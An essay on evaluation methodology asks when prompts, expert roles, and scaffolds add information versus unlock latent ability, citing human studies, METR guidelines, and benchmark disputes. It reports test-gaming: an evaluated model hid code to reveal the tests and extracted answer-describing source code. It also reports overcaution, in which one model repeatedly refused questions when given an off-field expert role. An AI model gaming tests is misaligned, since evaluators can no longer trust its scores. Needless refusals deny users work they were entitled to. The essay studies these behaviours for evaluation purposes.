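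This is evidence only about the direction of the effect. If thinking hurts people on some task, it is more likely than usual to hurt models too. An evaluator can't use this evidence to determine whether the prompt contained information, because the prompt included nothing about the strings, faces or vehicles in any of the six tasks. People and models can respond alike to an instruction because they share either a weakness or a strength.

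### How time and steps help people

Thinking usually helps people more than it hurts them. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people who deliberated longer were more likely to correctly answer questions that suggested a tempting wrong answer. Asking people to explain what they see also helps them discover broad, simple patterns, though it slows them down when the pattern has exceptions. Describing a face makes it harder to recognise, but putting things into words doesn't make people worse at remembering a spoken statement or solving a logical problem.

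These studies vary both thinking time and advice about how to use it. Prystawski and Goodman, in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (2025), varied only the time. They showed people a machine with five lights in a row. Each pair of neighbouring lights either always matched or always differed. Participants learned these links one pair at a time until they knew them well, then predicted one light from any other. Half had five seconds for each prediction and half had as long as they liked. Nobody could take notes.

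The 81 people without a time limit did much better than the 81 with one. For lights that weren't next to each other, their odds of being right were about 4.4 times as high, which would raise a score of 60% to 87%. Both groups had the same instructions and had learned the same links, so the extra time gave people no information about the lights. Part of the gap may come from missed deadlines, which counted as wrong answers.

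A simple model explains how time could have this effect. Suppose a person works along the row one link at a time and makes a mistake at each link with probability *p*. A light is either on or off, so two mistakes cancel out, and the final answer is right whenever the number of mistakes is even. Over *n* links, the probability of this is

P(correct) = ½ [1 + (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ]

A person with a 20% chance of a mistake at each of four links is right about 56% of the time. If more time cuts that chance to 10%, accuracy rises to about 70%. Prystawski and Goodman had expected hurried people to give up on the longer chains and guess, but their results looked more like people taking the same steps less carefully.

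Breaking a problem into parts may help people too, although the evidence is thinner. In *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 26 people two analogies mixed together. One example combined "seed is to plant as egg is to bird" with "dog is to pet as drill is to tool", but showed "plant" and "pet" in random order, so people had to work out which belonged where. Some participants could press keys to colour the words by one possible pairing or the other, and those who spent more time looking at the correct pairing did better. But the researchers didn't control which pairing people looked at, so perhaps those who had already found the answer looked at it for longer. Language models did worse when asked to write out both pairings before answering, and Russin and colleagues describe their results with chain-of-thought as inconclusive.

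### The false positive

The experiment with the lights measured the kind of false positive expected for "Take your time". An evaluator could make the same mistake with chain-of-thought prompting, depending on what they count as giving people the same intervention. Suppose two groups of adults solve MultiArith problems with paper and no time limit, and one group also reads "Let's think step by step". Most adults would have worked in steps anyway, so the sentence makes little difference, and the evaluator correctly concludes that the model's ability was latent. But a 2022 model that answers at once is more like a person who has to shout out the first number that comes to mind. If the evaluator tries to reproduce this by giving one group five seconds and the other ten minutes and a notepad, the second group will do far better. The evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the sentence added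 information, although neither the sentence nor the model has changed.

A defender of the test could reply that "think step by step" adds information because it is advice on how to do the task. This is a fair point when the receiver doesn't know that careful work pays off. For example, if an evaluator adds "think carefully" only to trick questions, people can learn from it not to trust their first answer. But when the same phrase comes with every question, it doesn't indicate which answer is right, and it is too short to carry more than a little information about the task as a whole. Also, the people with the lights improved without any advice.

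Liu and colleagues' results also bear on the reverse comparison, where the default is to describe each face and the intervention is the instruction "Don't describe it, just choose." This instruction would probably raise people's scores, as well as GPT-4o's. The human test would then class an instruction not to think as added information, even though it contains nothing about which face is right.

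It is a mistake to show people the model's finished reasoning, because the intervention being tested is only the instruction that produced it. A correct chain of thought usually ends with the answer, so it would help almost anyone, but the model wrote it without being given that text. If the evaluator instead pastes in reasoning from a stronger model or a human expert, that text comes from outside and may well add information, so the evaluator should show it to people unchanged.

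### Equal time and paper

The equal time limit suggested earlier should prevent the false positive, especially if everyone also gets paper. The scores below are invented. One task is ordinary multi-step arithmetic, and the other is finding the day of the week for a date such as 14 March 1879, which few people know how to do. Guessing the day at random would be right about 14% of the time.

| What people see | Arithmetic, 5 seconds | Arithmetic, 10 minutes and paper | Dates, 5 seconds | Dates, 10 minutes and paper |
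|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30 | 80 | 14 | 20 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 30 | 81 | 14 | 21 |
| Question and worked solutions | 31 | 82 | 16 | 85 |

In arithmetic, an evaluator who compared hurried people with people who had the instruction, time and paper would find a gain of 51 points and could wrongly credit it to the instruction. When both groups have the same time and paper, the instruction adds only one point. The worked solutions also add almost nothing, because people already know how to do arithmetic. For dates, the solutions add 65 points, which suggests that they contain a method. When people have only five seconds, the solutions add two points, because nobody can carry out the method in that time.

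People given the same limits may not make the same effort. In the experiment with the lights, people who could take as long as they liked typically answered in about 3.5 seconds. An instruction to work step by step might improve their scores just by slowing them down. The evaluator could ask everybody to show their working, so that only the content of the prompt differs. This suits arithmetic, but for a task like recognising faces it would lower everyone's scores and might hide a real effect. For such tasks, it would be better to set a minimum time before people may answer.

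The model needs a matching change. Giving it the same token budget isn't enough, because a model that answers "27" straight away leaves most of that budget unused. To find out what worked solutions contribute beyond extra computation, the evaluator should compare them with the bare instruction, which also gets the model to write steps. For text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, this comparison cuts the gain from 75 points to 14. Putting the working after the answer, as Wei and colleagues did, is a useful second check because it keeps the content of the prompt but removes the extra computation before the answer.

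Giving people paper and equal time still doesn't make them equivalent to models. Paper mostly saves people from having to remember things, while writing tokens also lets a transformer carry out longer calculations than it could in one pass. Equal time doesn't remove differences in what people and models know.

### Models that reason by default

Many current models write a long chain-of-thought before every answer without being asked, so adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt should raise their scores by much less than the 61 points it added in 2022. If it adds nothing, there is no gain to check with the human test. It would be more useful for an evaluator to measure how much of the score depends on the built-in reasoning.

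He and colleagues tested this on four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They let each model finish its reasoning, replaced the text with filler, and made the model answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, and the models still solved between 13% and 33%. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition for American high-school students, the largest model lost 82 points. These models have learned to rely on their reasoning, which is not normally replaced by filler, so the unfamiliar situation may cause part of the drop.

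The answer is easy to read off the finished reasoning. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the reasoning, even though the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the token-shuffled versions. Given only the first half of its reasoning on the 2024 AIME, the largest model got 33% of the problems right, and that half already contained the answer to 38% of the problems.

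This is consistent with Brauer and colleagues' results with dots, because filler can be better than nothing and still far worse than real steps. Brauer and colleagues compared filler with no filler on problems with a few short steps, while He and colleagues compared filler with complete reasoning on much longer problems.

A baseline without reasoning is hard to define. To measure one, an evaluator might switch the model's reasoning off or tell it to keep its answer short. Brauer and colleagues did this with Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason, and found that adding filler, text that seems to mean nothing, still raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 46%. When given a few examples and told not to reason in words, the model also wrote filler itself in 71% of attempts, and it did better in those attempts. A short answer with no visible working is therefore weak evidence that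 the model did no extra computation, and an evaluator should hold constant everything that comes between the question and the answer, including filler.

In some tasks, the best elicitation for a model that reasons by default may be to turn its reasoning off. GPT-4o scored 23 points higher on the artificial grammars when it answered directly, so an evaluator who tested it only with reasoning would have underestimated it. Liu and colleagues couldn't make the same comparison for o1-preview because they had no way to turn its reasoning off. When a model has that setting, testing it both ways is easy and needs no human participants.

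## Role framing and expert personas

Many prompts begin by telling the model who it is, as in "You are a professional French translator." Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested such roles to their users. The translator role contains no French, so if it improves a translation, the model probably knew the French already, though other roles do contain facts about the task. On hard factual questions, expert roles usually don't raise recent models' scores, so there is often no gain to classify with the human test.

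### How a role could change an answer

A language model learns to predict text by all sorts of people. Some text about physics comes from physicists and some from students who misunderstood the lecture, and a model that predicts both well has to learn how each of them writes. A role is then a clue about who is writing. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats language models in this way, as mixtures of personas. In symbols, a simple version of the idea is

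P(answer | question, role) = Σ_w P(w | question, role) × P(answer | question, w)

Here *w* is a kind of writer, and the sum runs over all of them. The first factor is the weight the model gives to that kind of writer, and the second is the probability that such a writer would give this answer. Assigning a role changes the weights but not what each writer knows.

Suppose a model imitates two kinds of writer, careful ones who are right 90% of the time and careless ones who are right 40% of the time. If the model gives them equal weight when it sees only the question, it is right 65% of the time. A role that raises the weight of the careful writers to 90% raises the model's accuracy to 85%. But if the developer has already trained the model to answer carefully, the careful writers may start with a weight of 95%. The model is then right 87.5% of the time without a role, and a role that raised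 their weight to 100% would add only 2.5 percentage points.

This may be why roles seemed more useful on early models such as GPT-3, which did well with Reynolds and McDonell's prompt about an expert translator. Lennart Meincke, who co-wrote a study of roles described below, told the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton that personas matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out.

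### Empty and informative roles

The role "You are an expert" says nothing about the task, whereas "You are a lawyer in Scotland" names the jurisdiction. This matters if a user asks whether a 14-year-old can make a valid will, because the answer is yes in Scotland and generally no in England. Naming the jurisdiction would help a person who knew both legal systems just as it would help a model.

When a prompt assigns the role of a lawyer in Scotland, the useful word is "Scotland", not "lawyer". An evaluator can check this by testing "You are a lawyer" and "This question is about Scotland" separately. If the second works as well as the full role, the gain came from specifying Scotland.

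Longer roles can also contain task knowledge. "You are a translator who remembers that *manquer* takes the missed person as its subject" includes a grammar note. Even a description of the user can affect accuracy. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested biomedical research questions with added descriptions of the person asking. Descriptions that fitted the topic raised accuracy for almost all of the six models, though the gain was statistically significant for only three. Descriptions that didn't fit lowered accuracy by up to 55% of its original level.

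It's harder to decide whether an ordinary professional role is empty when the task is open-ended. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, argue that a request for feedback "like a professor" also indicates which criteria and what level of reasoning the user wants. In one example, a user asks for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. When the request included "as a data scientist", the model added a warning that the large amounts of fluid used to treat sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. Those words contain no medical information, so the model already had this knowledge. But they may have indicated that the user wanted a more specialised answer, which would count as specification.

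### Expert roles on hard questions

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from OpenAI and Google on the 198 PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and on 300 MMLU-Pro questions about engineering, law and chemistry. The researchers asked each question 25 times with each prompt, because a model may answer the same hard question differently each time. The roles in the prompts included world-class experts in eight subjects, a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

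On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model's score. The only significant gain came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4). The researchers consider this a quirk of the model, but with dozens of comparisons, it could also be due to chance.

On MMLU-Pro, expert roles brought no significant gain for five of the six models, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved with all five expert roles. The engineering expert role, for example, raised its score by 8.9 points (interval 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, had no significant gains.

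Matching the expert to the question generally didn't help either, and a mismatch sometimes did harm. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was assigned the role of an expert in another field, it refused to answer an average of 10.6 times in 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. Evaluators should count these refusals separately from wrong answers, because they are not evidence that the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

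The baseline in Basil and colleagues' study included a standard system prompt that called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so they measured what a specific expert role adds to a flattering general one. However, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* by comparing 162 roles with no role at all. They tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions. Roles didn't improve performance overall, and the effect of each one was largely random.

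An evaluator who tries many roles and reports the best can mistake chance for a real effect. Suppose 162 roles have no real effect, but each one's measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best score would still be expected to beat the true average by about 2.7 points. That gain should disappear when the evaluator tests the same role on new questions.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested small models, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found that roles can make factual answers worse. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. The models also answered open-ended questions, including one about the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Mistral-7B correctly answered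 35/36 without a role. When given the role of a maths expert, it said that nine outcomes have a total below 3, when there is only one.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a role makes a model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. But with expert roles, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model probably often failed to answer in the expected format, as with Kojima and colleagues' yes-or-no questions. Such failures may be a simpler explanation for some of the losses.

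### Why the studies disagree

Hu and colleagues cite two earlier studies, *ExpertPrompting* (2023) and *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2024), as reporting that roles improve reasoning. However, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that roles can also make reasoning worse.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. Hu and colleagues found that models with more training in following system prompts lost more accuracy on MMLU when given a role, but gained more on safety tests. Two models trained to reason did better on reasoning, coding and science tasks with almost any role, even an unrelated one. The researchers think the extra text helped, not the expertise. To check for this, an evaluator can compare an expert role with an irrelevant role of the same length.

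The effect of an expert role also depends on the task. Hu and colleagues took their open-ended questions from MT-Bench, where another model grades the answers out of 10. Expert roles raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and lowered them by 0.65 for coding. The role of a "safety monitor" raised the share of harmful requests that one model refused on a safety benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%, though this isn't a gain in knowledge.

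Researchers who measure different qualities of the same answers can also reach opposite conclusions. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Quality | No role | General expert | Role chosen to fit the question |
|---|---|---|---|
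| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of all six qualities | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The average hardly changed because the answers became deeper but less clear. Roles slightly improved answers when users wanted advice, such as what to do about chest pain, and made them worse when users wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation.

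Ji and colleagues found a similar trade-off in newer models, using requests from real conversations. Roles raised the graded depth of expertise by 18 to 20 points out of 100 in four Qwen3.5 models and by 8 points in GPT-5.4, but made almost no difference in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Roles also reduced compliance with exact instructions, such as a required number of sentences, by 17 to 30 points in all eight models tested. Longer answers didn't fully explain the gain in depth, but whether roles seemed to improve accuracy depended on which model graded the answers.

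### Professors and soccer hooligans

A well-known experiment tested whether a role makes people more knowledgeable. In 1998, Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported that students who had first thought about professors did better on a trivia quiz than students who had thought about soccer hooligans. In one version, students who thought about intelligence scored 13 percentage points higher than those who thought about stupidity, or 2.6 more correct answers out of 20. According to *Priming Intelligent Behavior*, a 2013 paper by Shanks and colleagues, the original researchers suggested that people might use better strategies, concentrate harder or feel more confident. None of these would give people new facts.

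Shanks and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect with 475 participants across nine studies. O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues then organised a much larger attempt, reported in *Registered Replication Report* (2018), using a procedure Dijksterhuis had helped develop. Students spent five minutes writing about themselves as if they were a typical professor or a typical hooligan, then answered 30 trivia questions.

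The main analysis included 4,493 students from the 23 of 40 laboratories that met all its criteria. The "professors" scored 0.14 percentage points higher than the "hooligans", with a 95% confidence interval from −0.71 to 1.00. This is much better evidence of no meaningful effect than an ordinary non-significant result, because the interval excludes gains above one percentage point.

About two thirds of the students suspected a link between the tasks or thought the writing had affected their answers. Among the rest, the "professors" scored 2.3 points higher (interval 0.8 to 3.9). But when the researchers included all 40 laboratories, the difference fell to 1.2 points, and the interval included zero.

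The experiment doesn't closely match a role prompt, because the researchers told the students that the writing and the quiz were unrelated, whereas a prompt tells the model to answer in the role. There was also no group without a role, so the researchers would have missed any change in scores that both roles produced equally. A closer human test would ask one group to answer the questions as a professor would and the other simply to answer them.

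### Roles that changed what people did

In *The Creative Stereotype Effect*, Dumas and Dunbar (2016) told people to stay in a role while they thought of uses for ten objects, such as a fork or a pair of sandals. Of the 96 undergraduates, one third imagined being an eccentric poet, one third imagined being a rigid librarian, and the rest had no role. The poet group listed 92 uses on average, the group without a role 78, and the librarian group 60. Only the gap between the poet and librarian groups was statistically significant for the number of uses, but all three groups differed significantly on a computer measure of originality.

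In a second experiment, 105 students played both roles, with five objects for each role. They listed 35 uses as poets and 28 as librarians. Hudson reported a similar effect in schoolchildren in 1968, but no other team seems to have directly replicated Dumas and Dunbar's experiments.

Roles may also help young children to keep working. In *The "Batman Effect"*, White, Prager and colleagues gave 180 children aged four and six a boring ten-minute task and let them take breaks to play a video game. Hamilton College, where White taught, reports that children who pretended to be a character such as Batman or Dora the Explorer spent 46% of the time on the task, compared with 29% for children who talked to themselves in the first person. *What would Batman do?* (2016), an earlier experiment with 96 children, found that taking on such a role improved self-control and related skills, mainly among the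 five-year-olds. There doesn't seem to be a preregistered replication of the persistence result.

### Applying the test to roles

Real expertise makes a large difference on GPQA Diamond. Basil and colleagues note that people with PhDs in the relevant subject get about 65% of the questions right, while skilled non-experts get 34% even with internet access. Telling the non-experts that they are world-class physicists wouldn't teach them any physics, so we can expect an expert role that adds no knowledge to have almost no effect on people's factual accuracy. The professor experiments support this guess.

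But a null effect on people supports the unlocking verdict only if the model improves.

| Role and task | Effect on people | Effect on the model | Verdict of the human test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science expert, GPQA Diamond | Probably none | No reliable gain | None, as there is no gain to explain |
| Engineering expert, MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Probably none | Gain | Unlocked latent ability |
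| Lawyer in Scotland, legal question that names no country | Probably a gain | Probably a gain | Added information |
| Eccentric poet, uses for objects | Gain | Unknown | Added information, if the model improves |

The second verdict is right if the gain is real, because the role contains no engineering knowledge. An evaluator who didn't measure the model's baseline might reach the same verdict for GPQA Diamond, and credit the role with eliciting an ability the model already showed without it.

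Classing the poet role as added information is at least partly right, because the role indicates that the researchers want unusual answers. Dumas and Dunbar cite earlier evidence that simply asking people to be creative also works. If "Give unusual answers" helped as much as the poet role did, the role's benefit would come from specifying the task. The Batman role is different, because the children already knew what to do and the role only seems to have kept them working. Classing that effect as added information would be the same mistake as classing "Take your time" that way.

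The same comparison works for roles that make a model's answers deeper. The evaluator could compare "You are a cardiologist" with "Write for hospital doctors and discuss the exceptions." If both prompts improve the answer equally, the role was probably a short way to specify what a good answer should contain.

### Roles that imply ignorance

A role can also lower a score without removing any information from the model. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the toddler role reduced accuracy in four of the six models that Basil and colleagues tested. A toddler would get these questions wrong, so a model that plays the role well should get them wrong too. The score then measures both the model's scientific knowledge and how closely it follows the role.

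The definition of usable information assumes that a receiver can ignore an unhelpful input. A model that follows an instruction to act like a toddler doesn't ignore it, so its score can fall even though it could still answer as well as before.

Often the role doesn't even hide the model's knowledge. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six models with Norwegian pupils on a reading test. They told the models to answer like a typical 10- or 11-year-old, who "may not always answer correctly", yet all six scored between 96% and 99%, compared with the pupils' 69%. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this "competence leakage".

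Imitating a mistake can require knowing the right method. If somebody drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h, the average speed is 40 km/h, because the 120 km takes three hours. Many learners would average the two speeds and say 45. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) uses the same kind of mistake to argue that a model must know both the correct calculation and where the learner departs from it. A wrong answer from a model playing a learner is therefore weak evidence that the model can't solve the problem.

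This matters when the baseline contains a role. If an evaluator starts with the toddler prompt and deletes it, the model may improve a lot, although the deletion gives it no new facts. People who had been pretending to be toddlers would also improve, so an evaluator using the human test would wrongly conclude that the deletion added information. Before measuring any gain, an evaluator should check the system prompt for a role, especially in a product like a children's tutor, and should also test the model without the role.

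## Scaffolding with tools, memory, retries and hints

A role is only text, but a scaffold can also give a model a calculator, a memory and feedback on its last attempt. Some of these parts supply task information, and others only let the model do more with the information it already has. People may benefit from both kinds, so it is better to apply the human test to each part separately than to the whole scaffold. Researchers often call a scaffold a harness, and a model that uses one an agent.

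### The parts of a scaffold

| Part | What enters the system | Would it help a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator or code interpreter | Computation | Yes, if the task needs hard calculations and the person can use the tool |
| Search engine | Whatever it finds, often task knowledge | Usually |
| Memory of earlier steps | Only what the model has already read or written | Little on a short task, more on a long one |
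| Retries without feedback | More attempts | Somewhat |
| Feedback from a scorer | Which answers are wrong | Yes |
| General advice, such as "check your work" | Almost nothing about the answers | Only if the person wouldn't have done it anyway |
| Hint for one task | Task knowledge | Yes, unless the person already knows it |
| Plan written by a developer | Often task knowledge | Yes, if the person couldn't have planned it |

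A calculator returns only what follows from the numbers typed into it, while a search engine may return the answer to the whole task. An evaluator who reports that an agent "had tools" should therefore say which ones.

Feedback from a scorer can completely replace ability. Suppose a model guesses at random on questions with four options. With one guess per question, it will be right 25% of the time. If a scorer tells it after each guess whether it was right, and it never repeats a guess, it will always find the right answer by the fourth guess.

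Plans differ in how much of the task they solve. "Explore first, then test your guesses" would suit almost any puzzle, while "Fetch the key from the library" solves part of a specific puzzle for the player. If the model writes its own plan, the plan adds computation but no outside information.

### METR's three kinds of failure

METR's 2024 guidelines cover how much help an evaluator may give an agent before recording its score. METR wants the score to represent what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without the evaluator having to make all those improvements. The evaluator gives the model a good scaffold and basic training in using tools, then works through a set of practice tasks (the dev set) and sorts the remaining failures into three kinds. The score comes from a separate test set.

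| Kind of failure | Meaning | Examples | What the evaluator does on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the same fix works for almost all tasks | Refusing on ethical grounds; waiting for a human to confirm; a bug that cuts off the instructions | Fixes it, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix | Misunderstanding a technical concept; failing to use earlier information | Leaves it, after trying to reduce it on the dev set |
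| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for one task, but the fix may cause trouble on others | Checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out | Either fixes it, or works on it only on the dev set |

Some spurious failures come from the model's disposition, meaning its habits and assumptions. METR expects that an attentive person who can follow complex instructions could spot and correct these failures without expertise in the subject or special knowledge of the task. It also expects that GPT-4 could learn to recognise them, and that the same mistake will recur in the same direction. For example, an agent may write half a program and suggest that somebody else finish it. Anyone can see that the program is incomplete and tell the agent to continue. A complete program that relies on a misunderstanding of cryptography is a real failure, which only an expert is likely to notice.

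A failure caused by missing knowledge can also be spurious if adding the same text to every task's prompt would fix it. METR's examples of such text include the current date and an explanation of how the agent's tools work. The failure is real if the agent lacks a fact or hint that only a particular task needs. The prompt can therefore tell the agent that it can run Python, but not that the password is in the login file.

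This line depends on how varied the tasks are. The note on *manquer* could pass as general advice in a test of only French sentences about missing someone, because it would help with every question, but in a broad translation test it would be a hint for a few questions. An evaluator using METR's rule should therefore check whether the advice would still make sense for tasks outside the test.

If evaluators read only the failed runs during the test and then tell the agent to check its work, they also reveal that its answer was wrong. Adding the reminder to every run would be safer.

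METR had not yet run a full evaluation using this method. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or respond to fixes as expected, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". In its overview of the same materials, which it labelled version 0.1, METR warned that evaluators could overestimate a model if they wrongly treated failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they made the opposite mistake.

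### Who could supply the fix

METR's criterion for disposition often gives a different answer from the human test, because it depends on who could supply the fix rather than on whom the fix would help.

| Fix | METR's category for the failure | Likely verdict of the human test if the model improves |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring instructions that a bug cut off | Spurious | Added information |
| Telling the agent today's date | Spurious | Unlocked latent ability |
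| Reminding the agent to check its answer | Spurious | Unlocked latent ability, if people would check anyway |
| Saying which file contains the security flaw | Real | Added information |

Restoring missing instructions would help anyone who hadn't read them, so the human test correctly classes them as added information. METR is also right to let the evaluator restore them, because this takes no knowledge of the answers. The human test wrongly classes the date as adding no information, because people already know it, but a model may not know how much time has passed since its training.

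METR's question is probably more useful for predicting what a novice could do with a model, since a novice could tell it to finish the job but couldn't correct its cryptography. The answer to either question doesn't show whether the model already had the relevant information. For example, an expert may have to point out that a problem requires a certain kind of attack, even if the model could have described that attack in detail when asked.

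METR also recognises that people can have an unfair advantage. If a task is harder for agents because the people who tried it relied on information the agents couldn't get, METR counts this as a bug in the task.

### METR's current practice

METR still divides its tasks this way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff use a small dev set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. They also check for cheating and for runs that ended because the token budget was too small. METR doesn't seem to have published an experiment that tests the three categories.

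The fixes can change the result noticeably. A comment in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* gives GPT-5's time horizon as 137 minutes, or 161 without spurious failures.

Choosing among competent scaffolds may matter less. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial coding scaffolds with METR's own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct, the simplest, lets the model act, see the result and act again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others choose among them. When the data were resampled, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. imec, a Belgian research institute, got similar results from three coding scaffolds, each of which solved between 44% and 53% of the tasks.

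The commercial scaffolds caused some failures of their own. With Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed its own four-step plan, identified the solution as poor, and still submitted it.

Cheating can affect a score far more than the choice of scaffold. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another task, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. It suspects that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence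 how often models cheat. The leaked tests would have helped a person too, so the human test would correctly show that they added information.

### Guided subtasks in Cybench

Hints for particular tasks should be easier to study, because an evaluator can leave them out. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) gave eight models 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, where players exploit security flaws to find a secret string called a flag. The models tried each problem unguided and again with a series of questions leading up to the flag.

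One problem involves a login page protected by one-time passwords. The second question asks which file contains the flaw that lets an attacker avoid the password, and the third gives away the answer by asking which operator in google2fa.php is vulnerable. In an example run, GPT-4o got the second question wrong but went on to find the flag.

| Model (one attempt) | Flags found unguided (%) | Flags found with subtasks (%) |
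|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Average of all eight models | 9.7 | 10.9 |

With 40 problems, each flag is worth 2.5 percentage points. In 320 attempts each way, the eight models together found 31 flags unguided and 35 with subtasks, so the subtask questions made little difference overall. These 2024 models are far weaker than current ones, and some couldn't use the hints they got. On the hardest problem, which took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, no model could carry out the right attack even after a question pointed to it.

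Guided and unguided models also got different amounts of computation. Unguided models could take 15 steps, while guided models could take five for each question. A problem with five questions therefore allowed 25 steps in total, but only five for finding the flag. To isolate the effect of the hints, an evaluator would give both groups the same total number of steps, with no limit per question.

Zhang and colleagues also tried different tools with two of the models, counting the best of three attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 17.5% of the flags unguided with a basic command line and 20.0% with a more flexible terminal, while GPT-4o's share fell from 17.5% to 10.0%. With web search, Claude found one more flag and GPT-4o found one fewer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra options also made the tools harder to use.

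The human competitors never saw the subtasks, so we don't know how they would affect human performance. They would probably help people who were stuck, because the questions indicate where to look. If so, any real gain for GPT-4o and Llama would count as the result of added information under the human test, while Claude showed no gain.

### People and agents on the same research tasks

RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, compares agents with human experts on AI research tasks, and METR's time-horizon tests include tasks from it. METR generally gives people the same instructions and resources as the agents. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't measure the effect of any single resource.

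In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

This shows that people saved time, but not where the benefit came from. A better assistant may tell people something they didn't know or just write and test code faster. To separate the two, an evaluator could give one group the assistant's explanations to read and let another group use the assistant only to carry out exact instructions.

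### The Pokémon dispute

In April 2025, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were both playing Pokémon in public, and Gemini seemed to be well ahead. Julian Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) objected to the comparison because the two had different harnesses. Gemini's run had taken about 68,000 actions and Claude's about 215,000, but Gemini received more detailed text labels for what was on the screen and a text map. The developer of Gemini's harness, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, was also changing it during the run. He said this wasn't cheating because the project was still under development.

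The labels show how the human test can miss information. A person who can see a wall on the screen learns nothing from a label that says "wall", so the labels' effect on human performance would be close to zero. The models were bad at reading the screen, so the labels gave them information they couldn't work out from the picture. An evaluator using the human test would wrongly conclude that the models already had the ability. To match people to the models, the evaluator could blur the picture until people had as much trouble reading it as the models did.

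The blogger qingze argues in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that a test with an elaborate harness measures the engineer and the model together, and that evaluators should remove the harness if they want to measure the model. The argument for keeping a harness is that a model's poor vision may hide good planning. This matters less for Pokémon with newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only images of the screen.

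### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells, and players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each completed level by comparing the number of actions the AI took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level. (The foundation limits the credit for beating the baseline.)

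The foundation originally barred harnesses from its official leaderboard. It didn't want to measure the human intelligence that went into a harness, and its human testers had also started without training, strategies or outside tools. It supported the rule with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses for three of the public games and then tried them on other games. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another game, it scored 0% both ways. By METR's standard, this harness would be more like a hint for certain tasks than general advice.

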